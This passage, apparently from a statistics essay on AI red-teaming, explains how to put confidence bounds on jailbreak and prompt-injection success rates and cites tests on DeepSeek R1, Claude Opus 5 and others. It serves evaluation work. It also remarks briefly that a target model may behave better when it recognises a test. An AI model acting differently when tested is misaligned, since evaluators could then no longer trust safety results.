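The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 50 successes in 50 attacks, the posterior is Beta(51, 1). Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves an interval from 0.025^(1/51) to 0.975^(1/51), or 93.0% to 99.95%. For 0 successes in 50, the interval runs from 0.05% to 7.0%.

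This method's interval for a perfect score stops at 99.95%, so if an attack really always works, the interval never contains the true success rate. The tester can avoid this by cutting the whole 5% from the lower end, which gives 94.3% to 100%.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Statisticians often choose it because the resulting intervals tend to have good coverage. After 50 successes in 50 attempts, the posterior is Beta(50.5, 0.5), and its 2.5% point, computed numerically, is 95.1%. Brown and colleagues set the upper limit to 100% when every attempt succeeds, so the interval runs from 95.1% to 100%. With 0 successes in 50 attempts, the interval runs from 0% to 4.9%.

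The Jeffreys interval is the narrowest of the usable two-sided intervals, and it is too narrow when every attack succeeds or none does. If the true rate is 95%, about 8% of tests score 50 out of 50, and the Jeffreys interval misses the true rate in all of them. Those misses alone exceed the 5% that a 95% interval allows. Brown and colleagues recognised the problem and proposed a modified version that uses the exact two-sided limit for a perfect or zero score. Even a tester who generally prefers the Jeffreys interval therefore has good reason to report a lower limit of 92.9% for 50 out of 50.

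| Method | 50 out of 50 | 0 out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact, two-sided | 92.9% to 100% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Exact, one-sided | 94.2% to 100% | 0% to 5.8% |
| Rule of three, one-sided | 94% to 100% | 0% to 6% |
| Wilson | 92.9% to 100% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Agresti–Coull | 91.5% to 100% | 0% to 8.5% |
| Uniform prior | 93.0% to 99.95% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
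| Jeffreys prior | 95.1% to 100% | 0% to 4.9% |

In Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1, the attack's true success rate was probably at least about 93%, if the 50 prompts were a random sample and the judging was correct.

### One-sided and two-sided reporting

When every attack succeeds, the true success rate cannot exceed the observed 100%. The upper limit of the exact 95% interval is therefore fixed at 100%, and the 2.5% allowance for errors at that end is unused. For an observed rate of 0% or 100%, the two-sided 95% interval is in effect a one-sided 97.5% bound.

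This is an argument for reporting the one-sided bound of 94.2% instead of the two-sided limit of 92.9%. The one-sided bound suits a one-directional claim, such as "the attack works at least (or at most) this often". A two-sided interval suits a table of several models, where most scores lie between 0% and 100% and readers want to know how far each could be off in either direction.

The tester should choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval, and state the choice, before seeing the result. Suppose a tester plans to report exact two-sided 95% intervals but switches to the one-sided bound after a perfect score. If the true rate is 94%, about 4.5% of tests with 50 requests score 50 out of 50, and the one-sided lower bound of 94.2% is then above the true rate. In another 0.9% of tests, the score is so low that the whole two-sided interval falls below 94%. The reported range therefore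 misses the true rate in about 5.5% of tests, slightly more than the 5% that a 95% interval is supposed to allow.

A method that works well for two-sided intervals may also do badly as a one-sided bound. Brown and colleagues point out that the Wilson interval tends to miss too often on one side and too rarely on the other. These errors largely cancel in a two-sided interval, but not when the tester uses only one side. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound uses z = 1.645 and gives 94.9% for 50 out of 50. If the true rate is 94.8%, about 7% of tests produce a perfect score and therefore a bound that is too high, which exceeds the intended 5%. The exact bound keeps this error rate at or below 5% for every true rate.

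The report should state whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. For 50 successes in 50 attempts, the exact 95% lower bound is 94.2% if one-sided and 92.9% if two-sided, and a reader who knows the count can calculate either.

### Guaranteed coverage or good average coverage

With 50 requests there are only 51 possible scores, and so 51 possible intervals. The coverage jumps whenever the true rate crosses the end of one of these intervals, so no ordinary method can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. A statistician has to decide whether "95%" should mean at least 95% at every true rate or about 95% on average across true rates.

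Brown and colleagues chose the second meaning. They called the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones because it is the simplest. The journal printed their paper with comments from other statisticians, several of whom disagreed.

George Casella was uncomfortable with intervals that fall short of their stated confidence, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little. They also questioned how much longer an interval has to be to guarantee its coverage. Exact methods newer than Clopper–Pearson keep coverage at 95% or more with shorter intervals. For a sample of 25, Corcoran and Mehta found that the Jeffreys interval was at most 2.5 percentage points shorter than the intervals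 from these newer methods.

Brown and colleagues replied that the extra length could reach 8% or 10%, which they did not consider negligible. They also argued that most statistical models only approximate reality, so coverage is approximate in any case, even when it is guaranteed under the model.

Agresti and Coull also found the Clopper–Pearson interval too conservative. They favoured a correction called mid-P, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For 50 successes out of 50, the lower limit of the two-sided 95% mid-P interval solves ½ × p⁵⁰ = 0.025, or p⁵⁰ = 0.05. This gives 94.2%, the same as the exact one-sided 95% bound.

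For a perfect score on 50 requests, the dispute is only about whether the interval should start at 92.9%, 94.2% or 95.1%. The argument about approximate models is strong for attack tests, since prompts are seldom a random sample and judges make mistakes. But these problems usually add uncertainty, so they don't justify a narrower interval. The exact bound is the better choice when a developer offers a score of 0% as evidence of safety, because an interval that is too narrow makes the model look safer than the data show. It is also the easiest to explain and check, since for a score of 0% or 100% it needs only a root of 0.05 or 0.025.

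### Simulations with small AI tests

The statisticians in 2001 wrote about proportions in general. Two recent papers simulate small tests of AI models, mostly with questions that a model gets right or wrong. The same statistics apply to attacks, which either succeed or fail.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. The bootstrap's coverage was also below its stated level. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to their stated levels, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide.

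Scores of 0% and 100% account for some of the Wald interval's misses. When all true rates are equally likely, so are all possible scores. A test of 100 questions has 101 possible scores, so about 2% of tests score 0% or 100%, and the Wald interval misses the true rate in all of them. These tests account for about 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses. The share of tests that score 0% or 100% rises to 18% with 10 questions and to half with three.

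The simulation favours the uniform prior because its true rates came from the distribution that this prior assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

An average over all possible rates is also a poor guide to a model whose true rate is close to 0% or 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested rates near these extremes more severely. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that automatically chooses statistical methods for small AI tests. To pick its defaults, Arawjo used 12 fixed true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Arawjo ran 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of true rate and sample size.

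Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, including those of six models on nine benchmarks, and treated each model's score on the full benchmark as the true rate.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst-case coverage | Average width (percentage points) | Average coverage on real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 95.6% |
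| Uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 | 95.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 97.5% |
| t-interval | 83.7% | 16.6% | 20.5 | 91.5% |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 | 91.0% |

The t-interval is the Wald interval with a multiplier larger than 1.96, to allow for small samples. The larger multiplier makes no difference when the observed success rate is 0% or 100%, because the estimated standard error it multiplies is zero. Four more elaborate versions of the bootstrap did no better in the worst case, with coverage between 15% and 17%.

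Zero-width intervals at scores of 0% and 100% are enough to explain a worst case this bad. If the true rate is 98% and the test has ten items, 82% of tests score ten out of ten. Any method that then gives a zero-width interval misses the true rate in at least 82% of tests, so its coverage cannot be above 18%, apart from simulation noise. The bootstrap's average coverage was still poor in larger samples, at 69% for 15 items, 88% for 50 and 91% for 100. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed between 94% and 96% at every size from 15 to 100.

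The uniform prior's worst case has a similar explanation. With ten items and a true rate of 98%, a score of nine out of ten gives an interval that ends at 97.7%, so the interval misses the true rate if even one attack fails. Its coverage is therefore only about 82%.

In the simulations, Clopper–Pearson was the only method in the table whose coverage never fell below 95%, which is the guarantee Casella wanted, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average. Arawjo chose Wilson as the default for single success rates. Jeffreys performed about as well, but Arawjo preferred a non-Bayesian method for consistency with the rest of the package.

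The lower three methods had much better coverage on the real benchmarks, at around 91%. Coverage on a benchmark depends on how many models score near 0% or 100%, and attack tests often produce such scores. The fixed-rate simulations are therefore a better guide to how the methods would perform on an attack that nearly always works.

### How far a prior can move a perfect score

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are weak, so the data quickly outweigh them. An informative prior encodes a specific belief, for example that a new model will resist attacks about as well as the last one did. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior acts roughly like adding *a* successes and *b* failures to the data, so a prior with a large *a* + *b* can outweigh 50 real results.

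The table shows how four priors affect the inference from a result of 50 out of 50. Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates from the last three in their extra simulations, but here these distributions represent a tester's prior beliefs.

| Prior | Average before the test | Weight in requests | Average after 50 out of 50 | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 2 | 98.1% | 93.0% to 99.95% |
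| Beta(10, 10) | 50% | 20 | 85.7% | 76.7% to 92.8% |
| Beta(100, 20) | 83.3% | 120 | 88.2% | 83.0% to 92.6% |
| Beta(20, 100) | 16.7% | 120 | 41.2% | 33.9% to 48.7% |

A tester who starts with a Beta(10, 10) prior expects a success rate near 50% and gives that expectation as much weight as 20 requests. After 50 successes in 50 attempts, the tester's interval ends just below 92.9%, where the exact interval begins, so the two intervals do not overlap even though they use the same data. With a Beta(20, 100) prior, the tester would conclude that the attack usually fails, despite the same 50 successes.

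A prior can also make a score of 0% look more reassuring than the test alone justifies. Suppose a developer believes attacks succeed about 1% of the time and uses a Beta(1, 99) prior. After 0 successes in 50 requests, the upper limit of the credible interval is 2.4%, compared with 7.1% for the exact method. The exact method would need 149 requests without a success to reach the same limit, so two thirds of the apparent evidence comes from the prior.

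A prior belief about an attack's success rate sometimes has good support, for instance when the same attack has already failed on many similar requests against the same model. It is much harder to defend when the attack or the model is new. FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro found a success rate of 0% for direct requests and 100% for a public jailbreak, so a prior based on the direct requests would have been badly wrong about the jailbreak.

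Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout for this reason. An informative prior can give tighter intervals, but they have the right coverage only if the prior matches reality, and testers rarely know whether it does. A tester with a good case for an informative prior can report its result alongside the uniform-prior result and the raw count, so readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the 50 requests.

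## What zero successes show about rare failures

A model that gives harmful help on 1% of requests has a 60.5% chance of giving none in a 50-request test. Counting each successful attack as a failure by the model, its failure rate is 1%. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which here is 0.99⁵⁰. Another 31% of tests would have exactly one failure, for a measured rate of 2%, and the remaining 9% would have more. Although the measured rate averages 1% over many tests, its most common value is 0%.

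### How many requests a clean result needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a problem of a given size. If the tester is looking for any failure at all, the power is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is only 39.5% in this example. To cut the chance of a false all-clear to 5%, the tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the test needs 299 requests. For 0.1% it needs 2,995. (This is the exact one-sided bound solved for n instead of p, so the rule of three gives a quick estimate of 3/p.)

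| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 50 requests | In 520 requests | In 2,100 requests | Requests needed to keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |

AdvBench has 520 requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100. A judge that misses some successful attacks makes a result of zero successes even more likely.

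Researchers can easily mistake a sample with no failures for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment with randomly scheduled tool failures, at rates as low as 0.01%. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 groups of trials contained a tool failure. With at most 50 trials per group, about 88 of the 90 should have had none by chance. The original hypothesis predicted a sharp change in the models' behaviour at low rates, and in a combined graph the groups without failures would have looked exactly like that change.

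### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Safe models also produce clean results, so a reader needs to know how much more often they do so than unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio makes this comparison. Kaur sets up two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk" the model fails at a rate pᵤ, and under "acceptable risk" it fails at a lower rate pₛ. For a clean result on n requests, the ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ.

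The odds of elevated risk after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by Λ₀. If Λ₀ is 1, the result is equally likely under both hypotheses and leaves the odds unchanged. The closer Λ₀ is to 0, the stronger the evidence a clean result provides against elevated risk.

In Kaur's main example, n is 520, pᵤ is 0.1% and pₛ is half of that, because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often. A model that fails 0.1% of the time gets a clean result in 59.4% of tests, and one that fails 0.05% of the time does so in 77.1%. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77. Someone who initially gave elevated risk a 50% probability would lower it to 44% after a clean result.

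| pᵤ (with pₛ half as large) | Λ₀ for 520 clean requests | A 50% belief in elevated risk becomes | Requests needed to halve the odds | Requests needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.073 | 7% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49% | 13,862 | 46,049 |

The evidence is weak mostly because failures are rare, though the closeness of the two hypotheses also contributes. In the 0.1% example, the ratio would still be 0.59 if the alternative were a model that never fails. A 50-request test is similarly weak at higher failure rates, with a ratio of 0.78 for rates of 1% and 0.5%.

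Showing that a new model fails half as often as an old one takes more requests than ruling out a high failure rate for one model. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 requests in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%.

Kaur also assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 requests. Under that limit, no clean result can halve the odds of elevated risk when pᵤ is below about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 requests. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm is this rare, since the rates for catastrophic misuse are mostly unmeasured. The feasible number of requests depends on the task. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used an evaluation size of one million on templates of school mathematics problems, and gave an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate for models with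 no failures. A program can generate and mark any number of such problems, but a million varied harmful requests would be much harder to write and judge.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Suppose that the 520-request test finds exactly one failure. The likelihood ratio is then

Λ₁ = (pᵤ/pₛ) × [(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 2 × 0.771, or 1.54, in the 0.1% example. Kaur compares the two results in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. The failure provides 0.625 bits towards elevated risk and the clean result 0.375 bits towards acceptable risk, so the failure is about 1.7 times as informative.

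Whether a single failure or a clean result is stronger evidence depends on pᵤ. When pₛ is half of pᵤ, the two are equally strong if pᵤ is about ln 2/n, which is 0.13% for 520 requests and 1.4% for 50. A single failure is stronger evidence when pᵤ is below that rate, and the reverse is true above it.

Kaur offers the second half of this finding as a reply to critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, but it is easy to read too much into it. With 520 requests, a clean result is stronger evidence for safety than a single failure is against it only when pᵤ is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. The upper limit is twice the crossing rate, and there a single failure is no evidence either way. Above that, a single failure favours the safer hypothesis. At a pᵤ of 1%, for example, a model with elevated risk should fail about five times and a safer one two or three times, so a single failure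 is evidence of safety and a clean result is stronger evidence of it.

A failure can also show that the model is capable of producing a harmful output, and a clean result cannot rule out that capability. If a testing procedure wrongly reports such an output 5% of the time, a reproduced finding has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of the capability. The ratio for a clean result stays near 1 if the output is rare. Kaur warns against comparing the 20 with the 0.77 because they apply to different questions.

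### The cost of a wrong decision

How small Λ₀ has to be before a developer releases a model depends on what mistakes cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected cost if the odds of elevated risk after the test are at most 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds O₀ multiplied by Λ₀, so the condition is

Λ₀ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L × O₀).

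If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. A test with zero successes must then include 915 requests when pᵤ is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

Whoever sets the prior odds largely decides the size of the test. At a pᵤ of 1%, a developer who starts with odds of 1 to 9 needs only 478 requests, and one who starts with odds of 1 to 100 needs no test. A developer in a hurry therefore has an incentive to set the prior odds low.

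### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one trial

In much red teaming, an expert chooses each prompt after studying the reply to the previous one, rather than using a fixed list. Kaur counts the whole of such an adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. An expert who is wrong about the model's weaknesses could waste all hundred on the same mistake. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

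One failed campaign can still be strong evidence of safety. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, this is 0.11. In the 0.1% example, a fixed list would need about 4,400 requests with no successes to match that ratio. But if q₀ is 85%, the campaign usually succeeds against acceptable models too, and the ratio is only 0.67. An attack success rate doesn't show how far apart q₁ and q₀ are.

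Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure q₁, testers need to run the same procedure on a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. The control also needs enough runs. If nine campaigns out of ten succeed against it, the exact 95% interval for q₁ is 55.5% to 99.7%. At the lower end, a failed campaign against the real target has a ratio of 0.49 instead of 0.11. If the target behaves better because it recognises the test, even a well-measured q₁ will be too high.

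### Independence and the assumed failure rates

Requests in a benchmark often come in families, such as rewordings of one idea, and a model that refuses one member will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of requests, n, by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. For families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 requests carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

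Kaur notes that this correction is only approximate for a clean result. Suppose 520 requests form 20 families of 26, and the failure rate averages 1% but varies between families according to a Beta distribution, with a within-family correlation of 0.1. The chance of a clean result is then 8% by direct calculation, compared with 0.5% for independent requests and 22% using the design effect. The correction is too large here, but the test is still far weaker than one with 520 independent requests.

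Sampling more responses to each request can reveal failures that a single response misses, but it does not replace testing new requests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at a temperature of 0. Requests with no failures in the first few responses can have very different true failure rates. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the early results to predict which of these requests are most likely to fail later, and drawing the remaining samples from them.

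The failure rates in Kaur's examples are also assumptions, drawn from sparse published estimates, and Kaur calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". This is a serious problem if pᵤ is a guess at how often the model fails, because the same result of zero failures is strong evidence at 1% and almost none at 0.01%. It matters less if pᵤ is the lowest failure rate that the developer would find unacceptable. Choosing that rate is a decision about harm, and it depends on the number of harmful requests the model receives. Over ten million such requests, a failure rate of 0.01% means 1,000 harmful answers.

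### What developers disclose

In a preliminary review of nine public reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful behaviour. None of the reports gave the information about clustering needed to interpret such a rate.

That one result is probably from the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which Kaur discusses separately. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not state how many were harmful, so a reader can estimate how often a prompt gets a harmful response within five tries, but not how often a single response is harmful.

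The nine reports date from 2023 to May 2025, so they provide little information about current practice. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives more detail, including results from a test of prompt injection against the model while it used a web browser. With a set of safeguards called auto mode switched on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each.

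Counting by scenario, 0 out of 129 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.3%. Counting by attempt, 0 out of 1,290 gives 0.23%, but only if the ten attempts in each scenario are independent. Other results in the card make that implausible. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. If those successes had been independent and equally likely everywhere, about 41 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one. Only 11 did. The 2.3% is therefore the safer figure to quote. It also covers the rate per attempt, since a single attempt cannot succeed more often than at least one attempt in ten does. (Neither 3.70% nor the 4.30% for the model without extended thinking matches a whole number of successes out of 1,290, so the exact count of attempts may have been slightly different.)

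Anthropic got 0 out of 129 both with and without extended thinking, but it used the same scenarios, so pooling the results into 0 out of 258 would count each scenario twice. Its staff curated the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from a larger pool, so the bound applies at most to similar scenarios under auto mode. In coding environments, where lighter safeguards were active, attacks succeeded at least once in 4 of 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. VentureBeat reported that results also differed by environment for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which had an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a coding environment but a high rate on graphical interfaces.

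A rate just above zero can be even more misleading. When Claude Opus 5 operated a graphical interface with extended thinking but without safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded. All of these successes, about 15, came from one of the 14 scenarios. The exact 95% interval for the share of vulnerable scenarios runs from 0.2% to 34%.

According to the same card, the model declined all 300 harmful requests about elections, which gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the failure rate, counting each request as one trial. The section on elections does not give the number of responses per request, but there was probably more than one, because the model refused 0.17% of the 300 harmless requests, which is about half a request.

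### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A count of failures does not distinguish a request that the model almost answered from one it would never answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. It estimates each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour, and then measures how quickly the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of requests grows.

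Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

once n is large. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. If Q is this threshold probability, −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so the tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by 0.75. If each further tenfold increase does the same, −ln Q is 5.18 at 10,000 requests and 3.89 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.56% and 2.1%. A test of 1,000 such requests with one response each would nearly always produce no successes, but the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to succeed about one time in 50.

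Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50 because some misses were much larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the sampled requests instead of only those with the highest probabilities.

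Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but is only a proxy for useful help. In a smaller experiment with full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of its predictions were correct.

The main assumption is that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, which attackers violate when they adapt to the model. The pattern among the highest probabilities must also continue beyond the data, and Jones and colleagues checked this only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They note that real models handle billions of requests a day.

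Feng and colleagues extrapolate to more attempts on the same requests. Their Beta distribution gives no request a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted attack success rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the model to a different attack and found that it did not fit. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100. The researchers added a group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero, which keeps the forecast below 100%. But 0 successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so the data can hardly show which requests belong in that group, and the forecast for a very persistent attacker depends heavily on that choice.

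Another approach makes rare failures more common during the test and then corrects for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activations to create a less safe version. If y is a response sampled from the unsafe version, and h(y) is 1 when it is harmful and 0 otherwise, the original model's failure rate on that request is the average of

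h(y) × P_original(y)/P_unsafe(y).

The fraction gives less weight to responses that the original model would rarely produce. This method, called importance sampling, can estimate failure rates of around 0.01% from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would contain no failures 95% of the time. The tester needs access to the model's internals, and the unsafe version must be able to produce every kind of harmful response that the original could. If it never produces one kind, the estimate will be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the samples.

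## How the choice of prompts changes the result

In November 2025, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.98 out of 1 for safety on one set of harmful requests and 0.47 on another. Both scores come from HELM Safety, a leaderboard that Stanford researchers maintain. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six models on three such sets.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | AnthropicRedTeam |
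|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

On SimpleSafetyTests the six models look almost equally safe, but on HarmBench they range from 0.40 to 0.98. R1's overall score, averaged over five sets, is 0.87 and hides the weak result. A tester who used only SimpleSafetyTests could not have learned of this weakness from a confidence interval, because the interval accounts only for chance variation in which requests are drawn from that one source.

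### The benchmark rate and the generalised rate

An ASR on a benchmark can estimate two rates. The benchmark rate is how often the attack succeeds on that fixed list of requests. The generalised rate is how often it would succeed across the wider population of requests that the list represents. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues draw this distinction for tests of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

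Each rate needs its own interval because chance enters in different places. Let pⱼ be the probability that one attempt succeeds on request j. If a tester makes K independent attempts on each of n requests, the variance of the measured rate (its standard error squared) is

W/(nK) for the benchmark rate, and (B + W/K)/n for the generalised rate.

W is the average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which is large when the outcome on a single request is hard to predict. B is the variance of pⱼ across requests. B matters only for the generalised rate, because the requests in a fixed list are not chosen by chance.

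Suppose 50 requests have an ASR of 50%. The table gives the approximate half-width of a 95% interval, in percentage points, for two extreme cases.

| | Attempts per request | Benchmark rate | Generalised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds half the time | 1 | ±13.9 | ±13.9 |
| Every request succeeds half the time | 10 | ±4.4 | ±4.4 |
| Half always succeed, half never do | 1 | 0 | ±13.9 |
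| Half always succeed, half never do | 10 | 0 | ±13.9 |

Extra attempts help a lot in the first case but are useless in the second, where only new requests would narrow the interval for the generalised rate.

With one attempt per request, the formula for the generalised rate reduces to the textbook p(1 − p)/n. The textbook interval is therefore valid for the generalised rate unless that rate is too close to 0% or 100%, but it is usually too wide for the benchmark rate. NIST's *New Report* illustrates this with results on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

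A tester with only one response per request cannot calculate B and W separately. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which analyses the variance of benchmark scores in a similar way, uses three runs for this reason.

Other parts of a test can also be treated either as a sample from a larger group or as the only cases of interest. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately language learners express themselves. With three models as raters, a standard reliability coefficient is 0.93 if the three represent language models in general and 0.98 if they are the only models of interest. According to the tutorial, the higher figure supports only claims about those three models.

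### Fifty requests out of 400

Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 drew 50 prompts from HarmBench's 400 text requests. The benchmark rate is the share of all 400 requests on which the attack would have succeeded. For simplicity, we assume that the attack would either always succeed or always fail on a given request, and we call the requests on which it would fail resistant.

The binomial formula treats the 50 as draws from an endless supply. In fact the tester draws without replacement, so each success removes one request from the 400. If R of the 400 are resistant, the chance that a sample of 50 includes none of them is

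C(400 − R, 50) / C(400, 50),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and it simplifies to a product of R fractions:

(350/400) × (349/399) × … × ((351 − R)/(401 − R)).

The first fraction is the chance that the sample misses one particular resistant request. The next is the chance that, having missed that one, it also misses another, and so on. The chance of missing every resistant request is 26% if there are 10, 5.6% if there are 21, and 4.9% if there are 22. Because the chance falls below 5% at 22, we can say with one-sided 95% confidence that at most 21 of the 400 requests are resistant. The benchmark's attack success rate is then at least 379/400, or 94.75%.

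The binomial bound was 94.2%, so correcting for the finite list makes little difference when the sample is an eighth of the list. The correction matters more in larger samples.

| Requests tested, all successful | Most resistant requests among the 400 | Lower bound on benchmark rate | Binomial lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 94.75% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| 200 | 4 | 99.0% | 98.5% |
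| 400 | 0 | 100% | 99.3% |

If an attack succeeds on all 400 HarmBench prompts, the tester knows its success rate on the benchmark exactly. Its success rate across all harmful requests could still be as low as 99.3%, even if HarmBench were a random sample of those requests.

Attack success rates vary more from sample to sample when they are further from 0% or 100%. If the attack works on 36% of the 400 requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rates in two separate random samples of 50 would differ by at least ten percentage points about 30% of the time.

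These calculations depend on Cisco having drawn its sample from all 400 requests, which is doubtful because the sample had only six of HarmBench's seven categories. TechRadar's list of the six includes misinformation twice and leaves out both copyright and harassment, so it is weak evidence that the sample had no copyright requests.

If the team excluded the 100 copyright requests before drawing, the list had at most 300 requests. The same calculation then allows up to 15 resistant requests among the 300, a lower bound of 95%. This bound doesn't cover the 100 copyright requests. If the attack failed on all of them, the rate on the full 400 could be as low as 285/400, or 71%. Some difference between the two groups is plausible, because Mazeika and colleagues found relatively low ASRs on copyright requests, where a response counts as a success only if it contains the protected text.

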